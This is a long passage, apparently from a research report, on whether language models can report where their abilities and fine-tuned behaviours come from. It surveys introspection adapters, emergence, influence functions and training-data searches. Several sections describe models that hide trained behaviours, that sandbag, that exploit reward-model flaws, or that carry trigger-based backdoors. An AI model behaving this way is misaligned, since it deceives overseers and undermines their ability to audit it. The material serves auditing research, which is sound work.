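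In effect, the fine-tuning had done what Jack Lindsey did when he injected the concept of bread, except that the addition was permanent. Wang and colleagues then skipped the adapter and trained only a single direction to add to the activations. On the risk, city and function tasks, this worked as well as fine-tuning or better. Bozoukov and colleagues extended the test to insecure code and Make Me Say. The figures are the share of answers that described the trained behaviour:

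| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning throughout the network | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Minimal fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One direction extracted from fine-tuning | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| One direction trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The directions for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. When the researchers added the risk direction and asked about code, or the reverse, only 10–22% of answers described the behaviour the question was about. So fine-tuning does not seem to switch on a general "self-awareness" direction.

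If this explanation is right, training pushes the model towards the concept of risk, which makes it more likely to choose the gamble and to say "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The description matches the training because training on safe choices would have pushed both the choices and the description the other way. But the model would not be examining its choices to describe them, because the same push produces each separately.

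The training should then also affect what the model says about other people. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this. The researchers trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs, such as that the speaker is incapable, though hardly any of the reactions named the belief. The models then answered a questionnaire on other matters, such as how they cope with problems and explain events. Each question offered one reply for each belief, and the models chose the reply for the trained belief 31–41% of the time, up from 16.7%.

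The researchers also asked three of the models about two other people, one of whom never appeared in the training. The models' judgements about these people moved almost as far as their judgements about themselves, differing by at most 2.4 percentage points. The models had mostly learned a way of describing anybody. Adding one direction to a model that had not received this training reproduced part of the shift.

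This kind of training can also make models' claims about their abilities less accurate. When asked factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. This happened even though the training had taught them nothing about their factual knowledge.

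However, a single direction that pushes a model towards a concept can't explain how the model trained by Atkinson and colleagues learned to state 500 unrelated preferences as numbers. But these preferences belonged to fictional characters, so the result may be better evidence of how models put learned facts into words than of how they describe themselves.

The trigger experiment is a different kind of exception. There too, one constant direction was enough to make the model gamble only when the trigger appeared. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the direction worked by making the model attend to the trigger. Such a direction need not correspond to any concept the model has a word for, which could be why the model didn't describe the behaviour.

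### Teaching models to describe their fine-tuning

Since spontaneous self-descriptions are unreliable, several groups have tried to train better ones. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model. Each version had a favourite topic, such as American basketball, which it brought up only if the user's message began with a certain code. They then trained one additional adapter on 4,660 of these versions to make whichever version it was attached to correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

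They tested the adapter on the 100 remaining versions, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when they asked the fine-tuned model without it. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that did not appear in its training.

It couldn't name the triggers, though. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and the adapters got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested. This may be because a model can identify what it tends to talk about by starting to talk about it, but to identify the trigger, it would have to work backwards from the mechanism that detects the trigger.

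A second adapter reconstructed the headline behind a set of invented news stories, with an average score of 4.22. Neither adapter succeeded at the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about as low as the scores without an adapter.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got much broader results with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and far more varied training. They fine-tuned about 600 versions of the model to show behaviours ranging from odd verbal habits to playing down fire risks. After training the adapter to describe these behaviours, they trained it further to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

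One test of the adapter used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they had also been trained not to disclose. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best method, which did not use the model's internals. The adapter is useful, but most of what it uncovers may also be visible in what the models write.

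The adapter also produces many false reports. Two of the test models *sandbagged*, meaning they deliberately did worse than they could. With the adapter, they reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but models that had other hidden behaviours and did not sandbag also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. If one model in ten were a sandbagger, only about 19% of such reports would be correct. When the researchers applied the adapter to the original model, many of the behaviours reported were ones from the adapter's own training that the model did not have.

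Two of the successes also omitted facts that matter for claims about origins. In the first, researchers trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of the nine, the adapter reported at least once that the model had stopped refusing such requests, but it never mentioned the cipher. In the second, a model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in a *reward model*, the program that scores answers during post-training. The adapter named 16 of them, while the model alone named 2. But the adapter never reported that all the habits served to get a higher score, which was why the model had them.

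### Side effects that nobody planned

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose a behaviour and trained it in. Developers have more reason to worry about changes they didn't intend, such as a customer-service model that becomes readier to help with fraud after training on harmless dialogues. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues looked for such changes in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made and shared online (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, 2026). They measured how each model's answers to 1,523 harmful requests differed from those of the original model, then asked the fine-tuned model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither for a given type of harm.

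The table shows how often the answers were correct for models that the adapters had not met in training:

| Method | Qwen3-14B versions | Gemma 3 12B versions |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model | 12.9% | 29.4% |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| Probe reading the activations | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% |
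| New adapter that reads the fine-tuning's effect separately | 72.6% | 60.6% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing. A model could score this low by always giving the same wrong answer, such as that it had become safer. The adapters helped, but for the Gemma versions the standard one did no better than always giving the most common answer. When both the model and the type of harm were new, even the better adapter was right only 56.3% and 51.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common answer. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these classification results alone don't show a clear practical advantage over a probe, though an adapter can also describe the change in words.

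The probe's performance suggests that much of the information can be read from the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this, finding that the activations on unrelated text often reveal what the fine-tuning was for. An adapter may therefore be more like another tool for reading the model, with output in the model's own words, than a way for the model to report on itself. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the adapter draws out knowledge the model already has, because even a single added vector improved the reports, but they do not claim that this meets the strict definition of introspection.

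### Teaching a model to cite its sources

The adapters answer questions about what a model learned. To find out where it learned something, researchers have so far had to include the source in the training. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues did this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), using a small model of 1.1 billion weights and 100,000 invented documents. Each document contained facts about two to four fictional people, such as where they worked or studied, and each fact appeared in only one document.

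Every document had an identifier, made from parts of the people's last names. The training had two stages:

1. The model continued its pretraining on all the documents, with the identifiers included in the text.
2. It then practised answering questions and citing the right identifier, but only for half of the documents.

The test used the other half, so the model had to recall which document a fact came from without having practised citing that document. When it answered a question correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, unrelated to the content, its first choice was still right 39.8% of the time.

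The model learned to cite its source documents only under certain conditions. If a document's identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end, the model usually failed to connect it with the individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this problem but made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier at the end also worked if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. The model also had to see each document several times with its sentences in a different order.

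Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, applied the idea to real text from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers. Their starting point was that ordinary models can answer a question correctly and still invent the citation. They added an identifier to the end of each document and also generated extra training text that restates the facts in many ways.

A model that gives a correct citation of this kind is recalling a label that it learned along with the fact, not remembering how it learned the fact. The labels are trustworthy because Khalifa and colleagues attached them correctly. If they had swapped the identifiers of two documents throughout training, the model would presumably have cited the wrong ones just as confidently.

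A skill is also much harder to label with its source than a fact is. A model can learn where a fictional person works from one sentence, and Khalifa and colleagues made sure that only one document contained that information. A skill such as recognising authors probably depends on small contributions from a vast number of texts, so the model may have no single identifier to cite.

### Names, makers and dates

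Without special training, models can be wrong about much simpler parts of their history. In 2024 Kun Li and colleagues tested 27 models in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* and found that about a quarter misreported their identity or origin. After comparing the models' outputs, the researchers concluded that these answers were made up, and were not signs that one company's model had been copied from another's. The errors probably come from pretraining text, which contains many conversations with well-known chatbots. If post-training doesn't teach a model its own name firmly enough, it may give the most familiar name instead.

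A model's report of its *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends, is also uncertain. A model usually has to learn this date from post-training or from instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. Without either, it can only estimate the date from the latest events covered in its training text. That estimate will probably be too early, because people keep writing about events for years afterward, so the text includes relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff.

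Even the developer's official cutoff date can be misleading. In *Dated Data*, also from 2024, Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues compared models' knowledge with successive versions of the same documents, and found that the version a model knew best was often older than the official cutoff implied. Recent collections of web text include many old pages, and methods for removing duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. A model that correctly repeats its official cutoff can therefore still be wrong about how current its knowledge of a particular subject is.

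### Knowing what without knowing where

The bank's model might well report that it is risk-seeking, but its answer would be poor evidence of how it became so. Bozoukov and colleagues got models to call themselves risk-seeking by fine-tuning them on gambles, and also by adding one direction to the activations of a model without this fine-tuning. If the model with the added direction explained that it had learned from examples of gambling, its explanation would be plausible but false.

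Goel and colleagues asked, "What topic were you trained on?", which is closer to asking where a behavior came from. A correct answer names the subject of the training text, and this may be all a developer needs for a model with one unusual habit. It does not show whether the habit came from pretraining or post-training, or which examples caused it. The adapter had also learned to answer as if there were always a topic to find, so it could name one even for a model that had no such training.

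No one appears to have published an experiment in which models learn the same skill in different, known ways and are then asked where it came from. The closest experiments concern facts with labelled sources, or habits that models acquired in a single round of fine-tuning. Researchers can estimate which training examples contributed to a behaviour, but these estimates don't show whether the model itself has any access to that information.

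## What causes an ability that nobody planned?

A model has no record of which texts gave it an ability, but its developer has the training text and can save copies of the model throughout training. People can use these to investigate where an ability came from. Companies and journalists often call an ability "emergent" without investigating its origin. The word has two meanings, and neither identifies a cause.

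### Two meanings of "emergent"

In research on language models, "emergent" usually describes abilities that appear as models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and much better above it. On one arithmetic test, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Extending the trend from the smaller versions would not have predicted this rise.

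This pattern makes it hard to tell what is limiting a model. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings even with 175 billion weights, and its developers thought its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion weights and no major change to that design.

"Emergent" can also mean that nobody set out to train the ability. Wei and colleagues note that pretraining does not explicitly include the tasks. But a planned ability can still appear abruptly. Developers train models to follow instructions, for example, and in one experiment this training made models with up to 8 billion weights worse and helped only much larger ones. Author recognition may be the opposite, since it looks unplanned and nobody has shown that it appeared abruptly.

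### Can the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Language models write in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of one. Under *exact-match* scoring, an answer counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer of n tokens is

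pⁿ.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% raises the exact-match score by only about 11 points, to about 11%. Raising it from 80% to 95% brings the score to about 60%. Someone who looked only at exact matches would think the model had learned very little for a long time and then suddenly mastered the task, even though the average number of wrong tokens fell steadily. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and his co-authors gave credit for individual digits in addition problems, accuracy improved gradually as models got larger.

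Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answers while their scores were still near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on tests with short answers, such as multiple-choice questions.

Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold of its own, however. A model that raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 30% gains nothing if it still prefers another option. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore tested models with two measures that respond to any change in these probabilities. One was the probability of the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which for a single question is

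(y₁ − p₁)² + … + (y_C − p_C)²,

where C is the number of options, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75. One that gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the others scores 0.12, and lower is better.

On two large collections of exam questions, both measures still began to improve only when the model's *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that this led to a new definition based on pretraining loss instead of model size. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

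*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that requires a minimum number of layers, depending on its difficulty. A model with too few layers can't solve it, however its answers are scored. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every jump in ability is an illusion, but the problem is artificial, and it doesn't establish that the jumps in ordinary tests have the same cause.

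Researchers also disagree about whether partial credit measures the right thing. If the correct sum is 4,821, an answer of 1,821 has three of four digits right but is useless. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one of the partial-credit measures Schaeffer and his co-authors used, which counts the edits needed to correct an answer, agrees poorly with exact-match scores. On a word-unscrambling task, scores on this measure improved steadily with model size at first and then levelled off.

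*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), whose text dates from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Schaeffer and his co-authors seem right about long answers that count only if they are perfect, but their argument does not explain the minimum number of layers, and the turning points in pretraining loss are at least hard to fit into it. The dispute matters less for claims about where an ability came from, because it is about how suddenly the ability appears, and even a perfectly smooth curve would not reveal which texts the model learned it from.

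### How PaLM came to know Bengali

A well-known example of emergence, in the sense of an unplanned ability, comes from a segment on Google's AI that the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast in April 2023. According to BuzzFeed News, the correspondent Scott Pelley said some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they aren't expected to have". The programme showed Google software answering questions in Bengali, a language Pelley claimed it had not learned in training. James Manyika, a Google vice president, said that with very little prompting in Bengali, the software could now "translate all of Bengali".

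The software was PaLM. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper listed Bengali as 0.026% of PaLM's training data. She argued that a Bengali prompt simply draws on what such a model has already learned of the language. The training data contained 780 billion tokens, so if that small share is measured in tokens, PaLM was trained on about 200 million tokens of Bengali.

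A Google spokesman, Jason Post, replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, and had learned "on its own" to translate and answer questions, which Google had not trained it to do. Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, also objected to the ability claim, saying that nobody had explained what "all of Bengali" meant or how Google had tested it.

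Google's reply is about what it intended, so it could be true even if the training text contained many translations. But Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made a stronger claim at a conference in 2022. He said that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. Anyone with access to the training text could check that claim.

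In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) carried out such a search of PaLM's training data, covering 44 languages. One program labelled the language of each token and picked out documents, or parts of them, that contained stretches of both English and another language. Another program converted their sentences into lists of numbers that represent meaning and looked for close matches between the languages. By this count, 1.4% of the documents were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. The data contained more than 30 million translated pairs in total.

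Nobody had put these translation pairs in the training data to teach translation. One document contained a mathematics abstract in both English and French. In another, forum users discussed how to apologise in French for being disorganised.

The search found 43,046 Bengali-English pairs. Some are probably not real translations, because automatic searches make mistakes. To check quality, Briakou and colleagues trained a separate translation system on the French-English pairs, and it did almost as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. They did not repeat this check for Bengali. Even if most of the Bengali pairs were errors, Pichai's "never" would still be wrong.

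### What happened without the translations

To test whether PaLM needed the translations found in its training data, Briakou and colleagues trained new models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on samples of PaLM's text. They replaced the passages containing translations with other bilingual text, then replaced all bilingual text with passages that were each in one language other than English, and finally used only English. Every model received the same amount of text, so a lower score could not be due to less training.

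The table shows the quality of translation into English without examples in the prompt. BLEU scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the wording overlaps with a human translation. The last column gives the average score for 29 languages, including Bengali, that have relatively little text in PaLM's data.

| Training text | 1 billion weights: French, German, Spanish, Italian | 8 billion weights: the same languages | 8 billion weights: languages with little text |
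|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 | 2.6 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 | 2.0 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 | 0.4 |

The passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the text, but without them the smaller model's score for the four major languages fell by more than half, while the larger model lost less than two points. Even the version trained only on English reached 17.3, although it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. It may have used words these languages share with English, and foreign text the language detector missed.

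So accidental translations explain much of the small model's ability but little of the larger one's. We learn almost nothing from the experiment about languages such as Bengali, because even the 8-billion-weight model trained on the full mixture could hardly translate them. PaLM, which is far larger and was trained on far more text, averaged 30.9 on the same group of languages. Its training data included Bengali text and almost certainly Bengali translations, but we don't know how well it would have translated Bengali without those translations.

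### Searching, removing and comparing

Searching the training text is the easiest way to look for a cause. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this in *NanoKnow* for nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million web documents. For each question in two standard test sets, they retrieved the 100 most relevant documents, searched them for the correct answer, and had another model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. The check was needed because a document can contain the word "Rihanna" without showing that a particular song is about her.

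Of 3,610 questions people had typed into Google, 66.2% had an answer in the training text. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights answered about 20% of these correctly without looking anything up, compared with 0.8% of the rest. Larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in over 50 documents as when it appeared in five or fewer. The smallest models, with about 561 million weights, showed no increase. Having the answer in the training text therefore seems almost necessary for a correct response, but it usually isn't enough. The comparison shows only a correlation, and widely repeated facts may be easier to learn for other reasons.

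The strongest evidence that particular text caused an ability comes from removing that text and retraining the model to see whether the ability still appears. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run this test on small models, and the translation experiment shows how much the result can change with model size. The test can also miss a source's contribution, because a model may still learn the ability from other sources.

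Researchers can also find out when an ability appeared by comparing *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several open models, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, at about 20 checkpoints each. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 tasks that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task.

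Models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying text came first, followed by simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally many of the harder and combined tasks. The correlation in this order between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. It was 0.87 for two models from the same project, one trained mostly on ordinary language and the other with a lot of code. This suggests that the order depends more on the tasks than on the mixture of training text.

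However, the result depends on how one defines the moment of learning. When Liu and colleagues instead defined it as the point where a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the correlations were much lower. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than its parts, but exact-match scoring alone could produce some of this order. A model that gets each of two independent steps right 85% of the time will get both right only about 72% of the time, so it will pass an 80% threshold on each step before it passes the same threshold on the combination.

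Comparing checkpoints is most useful for ruling out explanations. If a model could already name authors before post-training began, post-training did not create that ability. But the comparison cannot show which of the billions of tokens the model was trained on between two checkpoints produced a new ability.

### Estimating the influence of one document

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document in its training text. *Influence functions* estimate what would happen instead. Suppose a model has given an answer q, and we want to know how much a training document z contributed to it. Let L(q) be the model's loss on the answer, which is lower the more probable the model considers it. If training had given z a little extra weight ε, the loss on the answer would have changed by approximately

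ΔL(q) ≈ −ε · ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

The terms are:

- **∇L(z)**, the gradient for the document, is a list of how fast the loss on z changes as each of the model's weights increases.
- **∇L(q)** is the same list for the answer. The ᵀ means that we multiply matching entries of two lists and add up the results.
- **H**, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the document's pull on the weights into an estimate of how far they would actually move. Weights that the rest of the training text holds firmly in place move less.

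For a model with a single weight, suppose ∇L(z) is 6, H is 4 and ∇L(q) is 2. The formula gives a change of −3ε in the loss on the answer. With ε = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.03, so the document made the answer more probable. If ∇L(z) were −6, the document would have made the answer less probable. To estimate the effect of removing one document out of N, we set ε to −1/N.

The result is an approximation for several reasons. The formula extends a straight line from the finished model, so it works best for very small changes. It also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would improve the total loss, but developers usually stop training large models earlier. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to simplify it. Adding up the separate influences of many documents also doesn't account for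 the possibility that any one of them would have been enough.

Laura Ruis and colleagues used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They took two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and estimated how pretraining documents totalling 2.5 billion tokens had influenced the models' answers to factual questions and three kinds of simple mathematics problem.

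For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question relied mostly on a different set of documents. For mathematics problems, the influential documents usually did not contain the answer, but a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same kind, even though the numbers were different. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or computer code. The researchers concluded that the models solved these problems using general procedures learned from many documents, not by retrieving stored answers.

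This evidence consists of estimates and covers only a sample of the pretraining text. Still, it suggests that a correct explanation of where a skill came from may have to name a *kind* of source, such as worked solutions or signed writing.

More recent research applies the idea to parts of a model's internal computation. Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that traces individual components back to training examples. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) aimed to explain a whole behaviour, a small Llama model's refusal of requests. They built a simple formula that predicts refusal from 75 features in the model's activations. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they made one small training adjustment and estimated how the formula would change.

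They also checked the estimates by retraining. Leaving out examples that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all 200. But the formula predicted the model's behaviour only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, its predictions of refusal were correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always predicting the more common outcome. An example with a large influence on such a formula could therefore affect the model differently.

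### What post-training adds

Post-training can also give an assistant a new ability, make an existing one more reliable, or bring out one that the pretrained model rarely displays. These changes can all look the same to a user, who sees only that the new version does something the old one didn't.

Changing the prompt can bring out an ability without any training. When Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate from English into Bengali and labeled the languages with their English names, it answered in Bengali only 66.5% of the time. When they wrote each language's name in that language, it did so 99.5% of the time, and its translation score rose from 27.8 to 43.5 out of 100. Adding five example translations raised the score to about 47 with either kind of label. PaLM's weights did not change, so it already had the ability. Manyika may have seen the same thing when a little prompting seemed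 to teach PaLM Bengali.

To find out whether post-training created an ability, researchers can give the pretrained model many attempts. If it succeeds with probability s on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually seem incapable to someone who tries once, but it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If post-training raises its success rate to 60%, users will see what looks like a new ability, although the model could already do the task occasionally. Checking for a success among many attempts works poorly for multiple-choice questions, because enough guesses will eventually include the right answer.

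Yang Yue and colleagues applied this test in 2025 to models that had received reinforcement training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. This suggests that the training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. Later that year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that much longer reinforcement training produced solutions to some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. So whether an ability counts as new seems to depend on the training and on how hard researchers have looked for the ability beforehand.

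Post-training can also create an ability by accident, as it did when preference training made OLMo able to detect injected concepts reliably. A model would be wrong to attribute such an ability to pretraining alone, or to assume that developers planned it because it came from post-training.

### Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers also make claims about where a model's abilities come from. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", and added that the improvements that help a model repair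 flaws also help it exploit them.

There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview can write working exploits. In one test, based on flaws that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But these results don't show whether the ability was planned, because training the model on exploits could have produced the same results.

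Carlini and colleagues claim that Anthropic did not set out to train the skill at exploiting flaws, and that general improvements produced it. Anthropic is in a good position to know what it set out to train, although outsiders have to take its word for it. The cause is harder to know, even for Anthropic. Its staff could test the claim by comparing checkpoints to see whether the skill grew along with ordinary programming skill, or by training smaller models without material on security. If such a model could not exploit flaws but was as good at programming as one trained with that material, general improvements would not be a sufficient explanation.

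The word "explicitly" also leaves a lot open. The claim could be true even if the model had practised repairing security flaws in post-training, and its pretraining text almost certainly included published descriptions of attacks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, drops the word and says that Anthropic didn't train the model "on security-related tasks". Pichai's remark that nobody had explicitly taught PaLM to translate changed in a similar way, and by the time of the broadcast it had become a claim that PaLM never learned Bengali in training. Both the careful and the exaggerated versions are now on the web, and later models may learn them as facts about how AI systems acquire their abilities.

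## Why does a model say an ability emerged from its training data?

A chat assistant that has just recognised an author might explain that the skill "emerged from patterns in my training data". Nobody appears to have traced where this particular answer comes from. Research on other things that models say about themselves supports four explanations:

- The model repeats what people have written about language models.
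- Post-training taught it a standard way to describe itself.
- The question assumed that it has a surprising skill and asked for a cause, so it supplied one.
- It inferred, as an informed outsider would, that most of its skills came from training.

Several of these explanations could be true of the same answer, and none requires the model to have information about how it acquired the skill.

### Borrowed descriptions

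The model may be repeating public claims about AI, such as Google's claim about PaLM and Bengali, whether or not those claims are true of the model itself. Models do borrow descriptions that don't fit them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives several examples from Anthropic's models. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

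Those descriptions fit people, but models also borrow from writing about AI. The researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers had planted the idea of a secret goal, so the reply does not show that Claude has one. But Claude completed the sentence with a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal.

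Text about AI can also change how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding more invented documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' scores for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment did not test how models explain their abilities, but its results make it more plausible that pretraining text about AI can affect what a finished assistant says about itself.

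*Agentic Large Language Models* describes what the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem. The training text contains so many first-person reports of inner life that a model can play a character who claims to be conscious or one who denies it. Neither claim is then reliable evidence of whether the model is conscious. A model's statement that an ability emerged from its training data is unreliable for the same reason if the training text contains many similar statements.

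### How an assistant learns to talk about itself

The most detailed evidence on where a stock self-description comes from concerns consciousness. Šekrst (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026) studied phrases such as "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" in Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of small models whose developers publish checkpoints from training. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a text collection that predates the spread of chatbots. For OLMo 2's pretraining text, Šekrst used a close substitute, Dolma, which contains chatbot transcripts.

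She gave the same set of questions and unfinished sentences to 66 pretraining checkpoints, and to OLMo 2 after each of three stages of post-training, and collected about 90,000 continuations. She also counted how often certain phrases occur in the training text. The figures below are occurrences per billion tokens:

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Supervised dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
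| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Dolma contains "as an AI language model" 742 times in 2.6 trillion tokens, while the supervised training dialogues contain it 1,737 times in about 0.65 billion tokens. The last row is a comparison with ordinary English, where people write about having no time far more often than about having no feelings.

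Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up the stock denial during pretraining, from the chatbot transcripts. She prompted the model with "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of pretraining, "access" had 96% of the probability and "feelings" about 0.1%. After supervised training, "feelings" had 25% and "access" 24%. The share of continuations in which the model called itself an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1%. Preference training then cut its rate of yes answers to ten direct questions, most of them about its inner life, from 25% to 12%.

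The pretrained model could already write in the first person as an AI, and in 74% of the cases where it did, the prompt had asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Supervised training made writing as an AI the model's usual behavior. This fits the theory in Marks and colleagues' paper that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *On the functional self of LLMs* similarly argues that a pretrained model has no reason to identify with any of the people it can imitate, and that it acquires beliefs about itself during post-training.

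If this is right, a model could learn from public writing during pretraining that AI abilities emerge, and post-training could then lead it to say this about itself.

Šekrst's study is limited evidence for this. Her models have only 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights, and nearly all the statements are about consciousness or other aspects of inner life. None of the phrases she counted is about where a skill came from. Her main contrasts were weakest for the question "Are you made of parameters?", which has a factual answer, so they may not carry over to factual questions about skills. The counts and the timing are strong evidence that the dialogues taught OLMo 2 the denial, but the dialogues differ from web pages in many ways besides the stock phrases, and she did not remove those phrases and retrain to test their effect.

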